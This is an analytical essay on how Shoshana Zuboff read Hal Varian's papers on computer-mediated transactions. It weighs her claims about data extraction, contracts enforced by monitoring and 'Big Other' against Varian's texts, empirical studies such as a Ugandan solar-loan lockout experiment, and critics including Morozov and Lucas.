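# Shoshana Zuboff's Reading of Hal Varian's "Computer Mediated Transactions"

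## The two papers and why Zuboff treats them as evidence about Google

Surveillance capitalism is Shoshana Zuboff's name for a form of capitalism that earns revenue by capturing data about people to predict and modify their behavior. In *Big other*, Zuboff (2015) gave the idea its first full academic treatment, basing it on a close reading of two short papers by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist. Varian's subject was the computer-mediated transaction, an economic exchange that takes place through a computer, which records it. He named four uses for the records besides bookkeeping: data extraction and analysis, contracts based on better monitoring, personalization, and continuous experiments. Varian saw these as improvements in how people do business, but Zuboff read the list as an inside account of how Google makes money and of the power it gains by doing so.

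Varian, born in 1947, is a microeconomist whom economics students know mostly from his textbooks. He was the founding dean of the School of Information at the University of California, Berkeley, and joined Google as a consultant in May 2002. The European Central Bank's biographical note, *Hal R. Varian*, lists auction design, econometric analysis, finance, corporate strategy and public policy among his areas of work there. He retired in August 2025, and Fabien Curto Millet is now Google's chief economist, according to the World Economic Forum's *Fabien Curto Millet*.

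Zuboff, a professor emerita at Harvard Business School, studied work before she wrote about Google. Her 1988 book *In the Age of the Smart Machine* was about how computers changed jobs and authority in the workplace. Lucas, in *The Surveillance Business*, traces her writing on the data companies from a 2013 series of articles in the German daily *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* to her 2019 book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*.

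### The lecture of 2010 and the talk of 2014

The earlier paper, *Computer Mediated Transactions* (Varian, 2010), is the text of the Richard T. Ely Lecture, an address to economists. Varian begins by observing that most transactions now involve a computer, whether in a cash register or behind a website, a fact he calls barely worth mentioning. Firms installed the computers to keep records, because a record of sales is the first step toward an accounting system. Once the computers were in place, the records proved useful for other purposes, and most of the lecture describes four of them.

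Varian discusses contracts first and at the greatest length. Two parties can make a deal depend on something only if both can check it, so computers that record more make it possible to enforce deals that nobody could have enforced before. One of his examples is video rental. Shops used to buy tapes from distributors for about $65 each, so they bought few, and the popular films were always out. In 1998 distributors began charging $3 to $8 per tape up front and taking a share of the revenue from each rental, while the shop kept 40 to 60 percent. Shops could then stock plenty of copies. This arrangement required distributors to know how many rentals there were, which barcode scanners and networked cash registers recorded.

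Other cases are much older. Around 3300 BC, Mediterranean shippers without writing or numerals put a small clay token for each barrel of olive oil into a clay envelope, baked the envelope and gave it to the ship's captain. The recipient broke it open and matched the tokens against the barrels. In 1883 James Ritty, a saloon owner whose staff were stealing from him, invented a cash register that recorded every sale on paper tape.

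None of these cases involves Google. It appears later in the lecture, as a source of search data for estimating current unemployment or car sales, as a company that experiments constantly on its own website, and as a seller of advertising. Even there, it is one example alongside an airline reservation system, supermarket scanners and Amazon.

In the closing sections, Varian moves on from the four uses. He compares cloud computing, in which a document sits in a remote data center and a whole team edits one master copy, to the electric motor, which eventually let factory owners lay out their machines to suit the flow of work. He then turns to "micro-multinationals", companies of ten or twelve people who coordinate work across the world by email and video call. Zuboff leaves all of this out. The omission is defensible because she set out to examine the four uses, but someone who knew the lecture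 only from *Big other* would take it for a paper about Google's business, when it is mostly about information and efficiency in general. In the abstract for his 2009 talk *Computer Mediated Transactions*, an early version given at an artificial intelligence conference, Varian asked what all these computers mean for economics.

Varian (2014) returned to the four uses in *Beyond Big Data*, this time in a five-page talk about analyzing very large amounts of data. According to the abstract, Varian covered customized marketing tied to digital assistants, continuous experiments that separate causation from correlation, and monitoring for market research as well as for efficient transactions. In the passages that Zuboff quotes, Google is far more prominent than in the 2010 paper, and its assistant Google Now is the model for where personalization is heading.

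Zuboff takes the wording of her list from this second paper and, like it, puts data first. Contracts opened the 2010 list. Varian seems to have discussed them last in 2014, judging by the abstract and the page numbers in Zuboff's citations, and Zuboff discusses them second. Of the two papers, her article *Big other* relies almost entirely on the later one and quotes the 2010 lecture only once. In that quotation, Varian observes that the computer creates a record and argues that such transactions have brought significant improvements. An ellipsis between the two statements replaces the sentences explaining that firms brought in the computers for bookkeeping. The cut is minor, but it removes the accidental part of Varian's account, in which the other uses came after the computers were already in place.

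### Computer mediation and the logic of accumulation

Zuboff had been thinking about such records since long before Varian wrote his papers. She first developed the notion of computer mediation in a 1981 working paper at MIT. She argued that information technology automates work, as earlier machines did, by replacing human bodies with machines, but that it also produces information about that work and so makes visible what nobody could see before. She coined the verb "informate" for this second effect. In the workplaces of the 1980s, the records already covered phone calls, keystrokes and bathroom breaks as well as the flow of production. Zuboff called the whole body of records the electronic text, and expected people to fight over who would get to learn from it.

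So when Varian wrote that the computer in the middle of a transaction leaves a record with further uses, Zuboff recognized the informating of an entire economy. They agree on this but disagree about where the uses come from. In Varian's lecture, they follow from what the technology can do. For example, a computer can observe how fast a car goes, so people can write contracts about speed. Zuboff holds that in a market, a logic of accumulation selects the uses. This is her term for the mostly unstated assumptions about profit that decide what firms measure, pursue and ignore. Her example is the airlines, which all have immense flows of information and interpret them in much the same way because the same standard of success applies to every one of them. She also quotes the legal philosopher Roberto Unger, who says that market economies can take many institutional forms, so the present one is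 not inevitable.

In Zuboff's view, companies with a particular way of making money deliberately built big data. The assumptions behind it are tacit, and nobody at Google is likely to have written them down as such, so Zuboff uses Varian's papers to infer them from what people at the company say about other things.

She also thinks the records weaken an old argument against regulation. Friedrich Hayek, the economist who gave free-market politics much of its theory, described the market as an "extended order" too complex for anyone to comprehend, and concluded that governments should leave it alone. If computers record every transaction in detail, at least whoever holds the records can understand the market, and Hayek's reason for keeping the state out becomes weaker. Later in the article Zuboff presents Big Other, her name for the networked system that records, modifies and sells everyday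 behavior, as Hayek's order made real and transparent.

The point is clever, but it relies on a stronger claim than Varian makes. He does not mention Hayek in the 2010 lecture, and the knowledge he describes there is piecemeal. For example, a distributor learns how many tapes a shop rented, and an economist gets an earlier estimate of unemployment. Hayek was concerned with knowledge scattered over a whole economy, much of which never appears in sales records. People at Google had some practical experience of the difference. In Conversations with Tyler's *Hal Varian on Taking the Academic Approach to Business* (2019), a podcast interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Varian recalled that the company had run an internal prediction market, which pools employees' knowledge by letting them bet on outcomes. Google would have had less need to ask its staff if it already had full knowledge of the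 wider market. The prediction market ran into trouble because the most valuable forecasts concerned secrets such as acquisitions, and anyone who saw the odds would have become an insider under securities rules.

### Varian as a guide to Google

Zuboff explains in one paragraph why she uses Varian's papers as evidence about Google. She grants that he is "not a Google line executive", meaning that he did not run a part of the business. But both papers take examples from Google, and Varian often writes "we" when he gives them, as when he explains that the company has opened its experimental tools to "our advertisers and publishers". She concludes that it "seems fair to assume" that his perspectives reflect the substance of Google's practices and, "to a certain extent", the worldview behind them.

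Zuboff (2019) drops those hedges four years later. In chapter 3 of her book, *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, she contrasts Google with Ford and General Motors, whose managers wrote eagerly about their methods. General Motors even let the management thinker Peter Drucker do field studies inside the company. Google guards its operations, and Zuboff cites a product manager's 2016 lawsuit alleging that the company expected employees to identify colleagues who broke its confidentiality rules. She therefore treats Varian as the nearest equivalent to the Ford and General Motors managers who explained their firms publicly, and looks in his articles for "hidden-in-plain-sight" clues to the logic of surveillance capitalism. She calls her method a kind of "reverse engineering" of his assertions. She adds that others have named him the "godfather" of Google's advertising model, but her main reason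 for relying on him is now the lack of a better source. That is a good reason to read Varian carefully, but it isn't evidence that his articles reveal how Google works.

The argument from Varian's use of "we" also holds only for the 2014 paper. Both sentences Zuboff quotes to illustrate it come from that paper. In the 2010 lecture, Varian writes about Google in the third person throughout, and the author's note lists his affiliations as Berkeley first and Google second.

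On the other hand, Zuboff if anything understates how close Varian was to the business. The ECB lists corporate strategy as part of his work, and he told Cowen that a paper he wrote in 1982 had inspired his model of Google's ad auction. In September 2023 the US Department of Justice called him to testify in its antitrust case against Google about a memo he had written in 2003, "Thoughts on Google v Microsoft", which is evidence that he had a part in strategy. But in the same memo he warned that "we" should be careful "about what we say in both public and private", and the department brought up other memos in which he told employees to avoid terms such as "market share" and "network effects". This advice makes him an awkward choice as a candid witness.

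Company economists may also need their employer's permission to publish. Tiku (2026), in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists*, quotes Brad Carson, who chairs a political action committee backed by the AI company Anthropic. Carson said that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new tech employers would not let them publish. He named no firms and was speaking long after Varian's lecture, so this proves nothing about Varian. But it is a reason to treat any company economist's article as one the employer was willing to have published.

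Varian's 2010 survey lecture for economists is good evidence of what Google did where he reports it, such as running thousands of experiments on web search in 2008. It is also good evidence of what someone in his position could tell fellow economists without expecting an objection, which matters more to Zuboff because she is looking for unstated assumptions. The lecture never uses the word "privacy", although Varian discusses transmitters in the trunks of rental cars and prices that depend on a customer's past purchases. Zuboff could fairly cite that omission as evidence of the tacit logic she describes. It could also reflect ordinary caution, or economists' habit of treating such matters as questions of efficiency.

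A company's purposes are much harder to infer this way. Varian himself says it is "hardly novel" to suggest that contracts depend on what the parties can observe. An economist with no tie to Google could have given most of the lecture, so most of it reveals little specific to Google.

The papers' value as evidence about Google also varies from one use to the next. Varian's discussion of experiments is largely about his own company. His examples of contracts involve car dealers, truckers and video shops, and the 2014 examples that Zuboff quotes are a car lender, an insurer and someone hiring a remote agent. Yet she bases her largest claims on the contracts passage. These concern Big Other and the "un-contract", in which machines monitor and enforce behavior in place of promise and trust. By the end of the article she describes Google selling an insurance company access to a customer's car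 or kitchen. That fear may be reasonable, but neither the 2010 lecture nor anything she quotes from 2014 is evidence that Google planned it.

This objection applies less to the 2019 book, because there Zuboff also examines Google's patent applications, as The Economist noted in *Is Google an evil genius?* in January of that year. The columnist complained that she takes the genius of Silicon Valley too seriously. That criticism was about the whole book, but it fits her reading of Varian, whose confident forecasts she tends to treat as a description of what Google is about to do.

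Varian could have cleared up some of this, but as far as is known he has not replied to Zuboff's article or book. Readers in an online forum thread, *Google official response to Zuboff's Surveillance Capitalism?*, looked for a response from any of the companies she criticizes and found none, though this is weak evidence. The closest he came to a reply was his interview with Cowen, recorded in May 2019, a few months after the book came out. Cowen asked whether the internet should make people worry more about price discrimination. Varian called the prospect of personalized prices that leave consumers with no surplus "ridiculous", because shoppers can easily search for a lower price. His answer does not address Zuboff's complaint, which concerns who holds the records and what the holders can do to people's behavior.

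## Data extraction and analysis

Varian describes "data extraction and analysis", one of the four uses on his 2014 list, as "what everyone is talking about when they talk about big data". Zuboff bases a separate claim on each of the words "data", "extraction" and "analysis".

### Data

Zuboff lists five sources of data, and only one, the records of computer-mediated transactions, comes from Varian. She adds sensors in objects, bodies and places; the databases of companies and governments, some of which data brokers buy and resell; and cameras, from smartphones to satellites. Her last source is what people do online for their own purposes, such as searching, emailing friends and clicking "like", where even a misspelled word is worth collecting.

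This everyday activity matters most to her account of Google, which has more data on it than anyone else because it runs the most visited website. But searching for the symptoms of an illness isn't an economic exchange in the way that renting a video is. Her case therefore depends mainly on data that Varian's term "transaction", taken literally, does not cover, although he uses search records in one of his 2010 examples.

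Google sold advertising instead of charging users because fees might have slowed its growth. The more it knows about users, the better it can predict which ads they will click. In a 2009 interview with *Wired*, Varian explained why the company gives products away: "Anything that increases Internet use ultimately enriches Google." Zuboff calls the resulting attitude "formal indifference", meaning that Google does not mind what people type or click as long as it can record this as data.

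Zuboff means that Google does not care what a search means to the person making it, or whether it does them any good. Google does use the content of searches to sell advertising, because someone looking for a mortgage is worth more to a lender than someone looking for a song. In the 2010 lecture, Varian explains that search engines estimate how likely people are to click on an ad, and use the estimate to convert an advertiser's bid per click into a bid per showing. That estimate depends on what people search for. Zuboff's claim is still slightly overstated, because Varian adds that excessive ads use up users' attention, so search engines also have to consider the quality of the ads. This gives Google some commercial reason to care how users fare.

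### Extraction

For Zuboff, "extraction" means that a company takes data without dialogue or consent and owes nothing in return. Her main example is Street View, the collection of street-level photographs that Google launched in 2007. Google did not ask residents for permission to photograph their homes. German authorities then discovered that some of the camera cars also carried scanners that collected data from private Wi-Fi networks. In the United States, 38 states and the District of Columbia sued, and Google settled for $7 million. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, a report by the federal communications regulator found that Google had intentionally intercepted the contents of communications and that many of its engineers and supervisors had reviewed the code.

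Zuboff sees a method in how Google extracts data. The company enters areas that no law or custom protects, continues until it meets resistance, and then fights in court or pays a fine that is small compared with its gains. She finds the same pattern in disputes over scanned emails, bypassed privacy settings and smartphone tracking.

The Wi-Fi case is strong evidence that Google took data without permission, but weaker evidence of a general method, because Zuboff also says that most of what outsiders knew about Google's practices came from conflicts. A list of disputes will make a company look as if it always pushes until someone stops it. Street View is also poor evidence of what Varian meant, since driving past a house with a camera is not a transaction.

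### Analysis and the loss of reciprocity

Varian notes that analysis requires specialists, and Zuboff adds that it also requires enormous data centers. Ordinary users have neither, so they cannot learn what Google learns from their data or respond to it. In her account, Google first extracts users' data, and the results come back to them only as a way to extract their money. She uses the term "surveillance assets" for data that a firm takes from users and treats as a source of revenue, and says critics might call them "stolen goods".

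Zuboff contrasts Google with the big industrial companies of the 20th century, which needed the public as both workers and customers. Her example is Henry Ford's five-dollar day, a wage that reflected the fact that the people who built cars also had to be able to buy things. Google's paying customers are advertisers, and it employed only about 48,000 people at the time of her article.

To show the scale of the change, Zuboff compares the top three Silicon Valley companies of 2014 with the top three Detroit carmakers of 1990. The Silicon Valley companies had $247 billion in revenue and 137,000 employees, while the carmakers had $250 billion and 1.2 million. That is about $1.8 million of revenue per employee in Silicon Valley and $208,000 in Detroit. Investors valued the Silicon Valley companies at $1.09 trillion and the carmakers at $36 billion. Zuboff doesn't say whether she adjusted the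 figures for inflation, but the gap in employment is large either way.

Zuboff draws a political conclusion from this. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that British elites accepted democracy in the 19th century partly because repression would have endangered their own fortunes. Zuboff writes that Google "bears no such risks".

The figures show that the largest technology companies need few workers, but not that data extraction is the reason. Zuboff does not name the three companies, but they almost certainly include Apple, which earned most of its money by selling devices to the people who used them. She also attributes the pattern to automation, which could equally reduce employment at a company that collected no personal data. And Google does depend on the public as an audience. It worried about charging fees because without users it would have little to offer advertisers.

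She also portrays the older companies too kindly. In *Capitalism without Surveillance?*, a review of her 2019 book, Breckenridge calls her account of a mutually enriching bargain between corporations and well-paid workers "misleading, at best". He points out that American firms were monitoring people's credit in the 19th century, and that she writes little in the book about the surveillance of factory work under Taylorism, the system of timing and standardizing each task. If he is right, large companies were gathering data on the public long before Google, including in the period Zuboff uses as her contrast.

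### Behavioral surplus

In her 2015 article, Zuboff barely allows for the possibility that Google uses people's data to serve them better. She corrects this in *The Discovery of Behavioral Surplus*, where she describes an early period when it did. Google's engineers used the spelling, phrasing and clicks recorded from searches to improve the results, which attracted more searches. She calls this the "behavioral value reinvestment cycle". Google and its users needed each other, so neither had more power than the other.

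But the cycle made no money. When the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, Google's investors pressed for revenue, and the founders dropped their opposition to advertising. Google began using behavioral data to match ads to individuals. Zuboff calls the data available for uses beyond improving the service "behavioral surplus". She redefines Varian's terms to fit this idea. Data is the raw material, extraction is how the firm asserts authority over it, and analysis is the "machine intelligence" that turns it into predictions for sale. Google's revenue rose from $86 million in 2001 to $3.5 billion in 2004.

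Zuboff's best evidence is a patent application that three Google computer scientists filed in 2003. They describe building profiles for advertising from users' searches, the documents they view and other signs of their interests. They complain that such information is sometimes missing because of "privacy considerations", and explain how a system could infer what a user has not supplied. A patent application doesn't prove that the company went on to do what its inventors thought they could, but this one supports her claim about consent far more directly than anything she quotes from Varian on data.

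Zuboff is less careful with a sentence about Google treating every user action as a signal "to be analyzed and fed back into the system". In 2015 she took it from *Big Data*, by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier. In 2019 she attributed it to Varian, which makes him look more forthcoming about Google's methods than her earlier citation justifies.

### Varian's own examples

Varian's section on data in the 2010 lecture is much tamer. He begins by observing that firms can analyze data from transactions to improve later ones. His main example is Sabre, American Airlines' reservation system. The airline conceived it in 1953 to automate bookings, but by its release in 1960, people had realized that it could also reveal patterns in them. Such systems later let airlines charge different prices for similar seats, a practice they call yield management.

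His next example is supermarket scanners, whose records economists use to study what customers buy and to construct price indexes that they can update much faster than before. Varian then describes his work with Hyunyoung Choi, using publicly available search data to estimate current unemployment and activity in car sales, real estate, retail and travel. Economists call this "nowcasting" because it estimates present conditions before the official statistics are published.

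Google's staff had made a similar discovery in April 2002, when searches for the maiden name of Carol Brady, a character in a 1970s sitcom, jumped. According to Zuboff, the searches came in five spikes, each at 48 minutes past the hour, as a quiz show aired the question in successive time zones. Both cases involve searches by large numbers of people and require no individual profiles. Zuboff worries mainly about such profiles, which Varian barely discusses in this section. The airline pricing example comes closest, since the airline uses its records to get more money from some passengers.

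Zuboff passes over Varian's statement that timely data allows "real-time analysis and intervention at both the business and policy level". It would have helped her argument that companies move from observing behavior to changing it. Varian doesn't explain what a business would intervene in, but "intervention" is a better clue to that shift than "extraction".

"Extraction" is also an everyday technical term. Database engineers use it for copying records from one system to load into another, and nobody need lose anything. In the 2010 lecture, Varian uses the word in his list of the four uses and in the section heading, but never in the section itself. He comments on a similar metaphor, "data mining", which he says was once a term of abuse among econometricians. He associates it with overfitting, in which a model fits accidents in old data as if they were real patterns, and not with taking something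 from its owner.

*Intelligent Technology* (Varian, 2016), an article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, calls the same use "data collection and analysis". Varian gives no reason for the new wording, and his definition is nearly the same as in 2010, that companies analyze records of transactions to improve future ones. His examples include carmakers that look for points of failure and corner shops that track their stock. So the word "extraction" added little to Varian's own account. Zuboff is entitled to use it for what she thinks Google does, but her evidence has to come from cases like the Wi-Fi scanners and the patent, and that evidence would be just as strong if Varian had written "collection" from the start.

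### Whether free services are a fair return

Economists can answer the charge that Google takes and gives nothing back by pointing out that people get search, maps and email for free. Varian argues that gross domestic product (GDP) misses much of this benefit because it counts goods at their market value. He estimates that people took 80 billion photos in 2000 and more than 1.5 trillion in 2015, while the cost of each fell from about 50 cents for film and developing to almost nothing. Most of that gain never appears in GDP. He doesn't put a dollar value on free services, though, and we can't tell from a count of photos whether what users receive from Google is worth what they give up.

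Zuboff denies that there is an exchange between Google and its users. In 2015, she writes that Google's tools are "hooks" that draw people into giving up data. She argues that people can hardly take part in society without these tools and have little idea what the company collects or how it uses it. She also does not want Google to pay users, because payment would make the practice look legitimate.

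This answers a different question from the one the economists ask. People can benefit greatly from a service without meaningfully agreeing to its terms, and Zuboff is persuasive about the terms. But she can't also claim that users get nothing back, because she acknowledges in her 2019 book that Google kept using some of the data to improve its services after it turned to advertising.

### Surveillance or ordinary competition

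The critic Evgeny Morozov thinks Zuboff has the explanation backwards. In the subtitle of *Capitalism's New Clothes*, an essay for The Baffler, Morozov (2019) complains that she emphasizes surveillance at the expense of capitalism. A detailed summary in Spanish, also titled *Capitalism's new clothes* (cristobalrn, 2021), sets out his argument that technology companies, like all companies, seek long-term profit by trying to outgrow their rivals, pushing costs onto others and using political influence, and that they collect data where it helps.

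Morozov gives examples of companies that fit badly into Zuboff's scheme. Amazon uses data from its Kindle reader both to recommend books and to show ads, so in her terms it both serves customers and exploits them. Uber lost billions of dollars a year while investors kept funding it. Morozov thinks they were paying for a chance to beat the competition and that data was secondary. He also accuses Zuboff of circular reasoning because she explains companies' surveillance by saying that surveillance capitalism requires it. Finally, he warns that anyone who infers an economic system from what executives say will tend to find novelty where there is none, which applies directly to her use of Varian.

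Zuboff's own history supports Morozov's main point. Google's founders disliked advertising until their investors demanded revenue, so the search for profit came first and surveillance was the means. She does say that competition and profit maximization still operate under surveillance capitalism. But Morozov's theory is so general that it would fit almost any company, and it does not explain why Google made its money by profiling people rather than charging them a subscription. Zuboff's account of 2000 to 2004 helps explain that choice, even if it does not show that surveillance capitalism is a new economic order.

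Lucas, reviewing the book in New Left Review, attacks the idea of a surplus. Zuboff writes that early Google "used up" the value of behavioral data in improving search, but a company can use the same record any number of times. If Google uses one search both to correct its spelling suggestions and to choose an ad, no part of it is left over. Lucas concludes that Zuboff is describing two uses of data rather than two quantities of it.

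That seems right, and it makes "surplus" a poor name. But the distinction of purpose still holds. The inventors in the 2003 patent wanted to infer facts about people, including facts those people had not provided, specifically to target ads.

Lucas also doubts that such companies can dominate the economy. Advertising is a cost to the firms that buy it, so their profits limit what Google can earn. Consumers' incomes are also limited, so even a company with perfect predictions could not guarantee more sales to every advertiser at once.

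### The value of user data in United States v. Google

The antitrust case in which Varian testified gives some indication of how much user data matters to Google. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and search text ads, and had charged advertisers more than it could have under competition, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. In September 2025, he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser. But he ordered it to give rivals some of its search index and some of its data on how users interact with search, according to the Justice Department's *Department of Justice Wins Significant Remedies Against Google*.

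Google asked him to suspend the order while it appealed. MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate* reports that Google argued competitors would gain "vast amounts of Google's proprietary information" and that sharing would endanger the privacy of hundreds of millions of Americans. In May 2026, Google asked the appeals court to overturn the whole ruling, according to PPC Land's *Google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026). The government has also appealed, seeking tougher remedies. The court had not yet scheduled oral argument when the Justice Department filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on October 21.

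Google's resistance fits Zuboff's term "surveillance assets" fairly well, although the proprietary information includes its index of the web as well as records of users. Zuboff also anticipated the appeal to privacy, writing in 2015 that companies that had accumulated other people's privacy rights could invoke privacy to keep their own operations obscure. Google may still be right about the risk, since the order would give more parties access to people's searches. Zuboff would have little reason to welcome the order either. By Morozov's account, she sees little use in breaking up the big technology companies if the result is ten surveillance capitalists instead of two.

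The legal case, though, is about monopoly, which is closer to Morozov's explanation than to Zuboff's. The judge wants rivals to have the data so that they can compete in search, and Zuboff considers improving search the benign use of data. The order also supports Lucas's point that data isn't scarce, because Google would keep everything it handed over. Google would lose only its exclusive hold on the data, which it is fighting hard to keep.

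## Contracts enforced by monitoring

The simplest contract, in Varian's account, has the form "I will do X if you do Y". It works only if both sides can verify whether Y happened. A café customer can see whether there is coffee in the cup, but a car-rental agency can't see how fast its customers drive, so it can't offer them a deal that depends on speed. Varian argues that computers make such deals possible by recording more of what people do.

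In Varian's main example, a car rental agency's insurance costs depend on its accident rate, which depends on how fast customers drive. He supposes that all renters would gladly keep to the speed limit in return for a lower fee. Without a way to check, every customer would promise to drive slowly and some would speed anyway. A transmitter in the trunk that records the car's speed solves this problem. The renters pay less, the agency has fewer accidents, and nobody is worse off, which economists call a Pareto improvement.

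Varian's other main example is the starter-interrupt device, which lets a lender stop a car from starting when the borrower misses payments. In 2010 he reported that dealers were already selling cars with these devices. He returned to the example in 2014, in a passage Zuboff quotes, writing that a lender can use the "vehicular monitoring system" to keep the car from starting and to find out where to collect it.

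### What a lock does to the price of a loan

An invented example shows why a lender would want such a device. Suppose a lender makes loans of $1,000, has no other costs, and gets nothing back from borrowers who default. If 30 percent default, each remaining borrower must repay $1,000 divided by 0.7, or about $1,429, for the lender to break even. If a lock reduces default to 12 percent, the break-even repayment falls to $1,000 divided by 0.88, or about $1,136.

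Competing lenders would pass that $292 saving on to borrowers. Those who would have repaid anyway would pay less, and some people who could not afford a loan at $1,429 could now take one. But a lender without competitors could keep charging $1,429 and make about $257 per loan. Reliable borrowers would then have a lock on their car without paying any less.

Of every 100 borrowers, 12 still default, and they now lose the use of the car and perhaps the job they drive to. Another 18 who would have defaulted before now pay. Some of them could have paid all along and others may be skipping the rent to do it, but the default rate doesn't distinguish between the two.

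In *Digital Collateral*, Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2021) tested a lock of this kind in Uganda. They worked with Fenix International, which sells home solar systems on installments and can switch them off remotely. Fenix also lends money for school fees to customers with a good payment record, using the solar system as security. The researchers randomly offered some customers a loan with the lock and others the same loan without it. A third group accepted a loan with the lock and then learned that Fenix would not use it, and a control group got no offer.

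The third group helps explain why locks work. These customers had been willing to accept a lock, like those in the first group, but unexpectedly had no lock to fear. Comparing them with the first group isolates the lock's effect on how people behave once they have the money, and comparing them with customers who were never offered a lock shows its effect on who borrows.

The share of borrowers who repaid in full was 19 percentage points higher with the lock. About two-thirds of the improvement in repayment came from changed behavior and one-third from riskier customers turning the loan down. Take-up was 44 percent with the lock and 51 percent without. Loans without a lock lost a lot of money. The lock raised the lender's annual rate of return by 38 points according to the working paper and by 49 according to the journal version, Gertler, Green and Wolfram (2024).

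This strongly supports Varian's claim that such technology can make new transactions possible. School enrollment also rose from 88 to 91 percent among children in households that got a loan offer. The lock did not directly cause this increase, since the figure includes loans without a lock, but no lender would keep making those loans for long.

But the median household with a locked loan spent 50 of the first 200 days locked out of its solar system. Sun-Connect's *Remote Lockouts* describes a borrower named Harima who had understood and agreed to the terms but still felt ashamed on the nights she spent in the dark. A lockout deprives the household of the use of its solar system without giving the lender a panel to sell. Gertler and colleagues therefore conclude that a moderate lock can be better for welfare than a very effective one.

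They also expect the gains to be larger in poorer countries, where lenders can rarely repossess anything. American car lenders could already have a car towed, so the Ugandan results probably overstate how much starter-interrupt devices help American borrowers.

### Varian's caveats, and monitored drivers and workers

Varian gave two caveats to his argument in 2010, and Zuboff's article mentions neither. He says he is not claiming that more information necessarily makes contracts more efficient, and cites a counterexample by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. The usual illustration is insurance. Homeowners can share the risk of fire when they don't know whose house will burn down, but if everyone knew in advance which house it would be, nobody would insure its owner.

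The other caveat, in a footnote to the rental-car example, is that the transmitter may make drivers who prefer to speed worse off. Without it, they pay the same fee as careful drivers, who in effect subsidize them, but the transmitter lets the agency charge them more. The footnote makes Varian look less naive than he does in *Big other*, but it would also have helped Zuboff, because he concedes there that monitoring can make some people worse off even in his standard example.

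Making the monitoring voluntary may not protect drivers, because of what economists call unraveling. If careful drivers accept it for a discount, the remaining drivers are riskier on average and their premiums rise. That pushes the more careful of them to accept it too, until refusing becomes very expensive.

In *Buying Data from Consumers*, Jin and Vasserman (2021) studied a voluntary program at a large American car insurer that offered drivers a possible discount for accepting short-term tracking. According to NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market*, they had data on more than one million customers from 2012 to 2016. Safer drivers were more likely to sign up, and participants became 30 percent safer while the insurer tracked them. Jin and Vasserman estimate that the program produced large gains in profit and welfare.

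Many drivers were reluctant to join, though, so the insurer had to offer large discounts. In an earlier version of the paper, Jin and Vasserman found that in a competitive market this reluctance kept the unmonitored group from unraveling. Drivers could therefore refuse monitoring and still get a tolerable price. That may not last if people get used to tracking, as Varian expects.

Employees have less choice. Varian's 2014 paper cites a New York Times story about theft in restaurants, and the research behind that story supports his claim about efficiency. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2015) uses data from 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that installed software to detect theft by staff. The firms adopted the software at different times, so the researchers could compare changes at restaurants with it to changes at those still without it.

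Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because workers changed their behavior and not because dishonest ones left. Revenue increased by about 7 percent, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*, and staff earned more in legitimate tips. The software came from NCR, the company that grew out of James Ritty's cash register. Varian reports a belief that the register made shopkeepers willing to hire outside their families. If so, monitoring let strangers who would not otherwise have trusted each other work together.

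### Zuboff's "un-contract"

Zuboff denies that these arrangements are contracts at all. In her view, people need contracts because they can't be certain what others will do. They make promises, decide whom to trust, and turn to the law if a promise is broken. A machine that observes and enforces every term removes this uncertainty, along with the need for trust and the chance to develop it. She calls the result the "un-contract" and compares it to a prisoner's electronic ankle bracelet.

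Zuboff takes part of this argument from the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that contracts exist because people have limited foresight and sometimes take advantage of each other. She thinks Varian is aiming for a "contract utopia" without these problems, which would require unlimited powers of reasoning and events that everyone can observe. Williamson thought such conditions belonged to a world of planning. In the actual world of "governance", he argued, relationships that involve personal trust survive more stress and adapt better, other things being equal.

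But a starter-interrupt device provides nothing like that certainty. It responds to whether the lender's system has registered a payment, and that system may have no record of whether the borrower has lost a job, is on the way to a hospital, or paid on time but was marked late by a clerical error. Someone still has to decide what to do in cases the contract does not cover. Williamson supports Zuboff's argument better on adaptability, because a lender who can switch off the car has less reason to call the borrower and work out a new schedule.

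Zuboff's other main authority is the philosopher Hannah Arendt, who argues that promises let free people rely on each other without controlling each other. Promises remove only some of the unpredictability of human affairs, and Arendt thinks people must accept the rest if they are to be free. The only alternative she sees to promising is a mastery that depends on domination. Zuboff concludes that Varian's contracts replace promising with mastery.

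Arendt was writing about a community of equals, and lenders and people with bad credit have never been equals. Zuboff compares the monitored contract with a promise between equals, while Varian compares it with having no deal at all. Varian's comparison fits the Ugandan loans better, but Zuboff's is a better fit for insured drivers and restaurant workers, who had contracts before anyone monitored them. A locked loan also still requires trust, because the borrower has to rely on the lender to use the switch properly and has no similar control over the lender.

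Varian's 2010 list of "more efficient contracts" contains better evidence for Zuboff's reading than anything she quotes. It includes breathalyzer locks, which many states require for drunk drivers, and Ford's MyKey system, which lets parents limit a teenager's speed and radio volume. Both may be good ideas, but a state or a parent imposes them on the driver, and Varian doesn't mention that he has moved from agreement to control.

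### From the un-contract to Big Other

Zuboff reasons that if machines can enforce behavior without anyone's continuing consent, the result is a new kind of power rather than a new kind of contract. She calls this power Big Other and says it extends "from toasters to bodies". In her 1988 book, she compared the computerized workplace to the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. Workers could go home from that workplace, but she thinks there is no way out of Big Other. She also thinks people will eventually stop choosing to conform and merely respond to rewards and punishments.

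Very little of this is in Varian's writing. Besides the car lender, Zuboff reports two of his examples from 2014: an insurer that checks whether customers drive safely, and someone who hires an agent in a distant place and verifies the work with the location, time stamps and photos from the agent's phone. Zuboff adds the single inescapable system and the loss of will. In her conclusion, she imagines an insurer that turns off a customer's car for speeding and locks the fridge when the customer eats too much ice cream.

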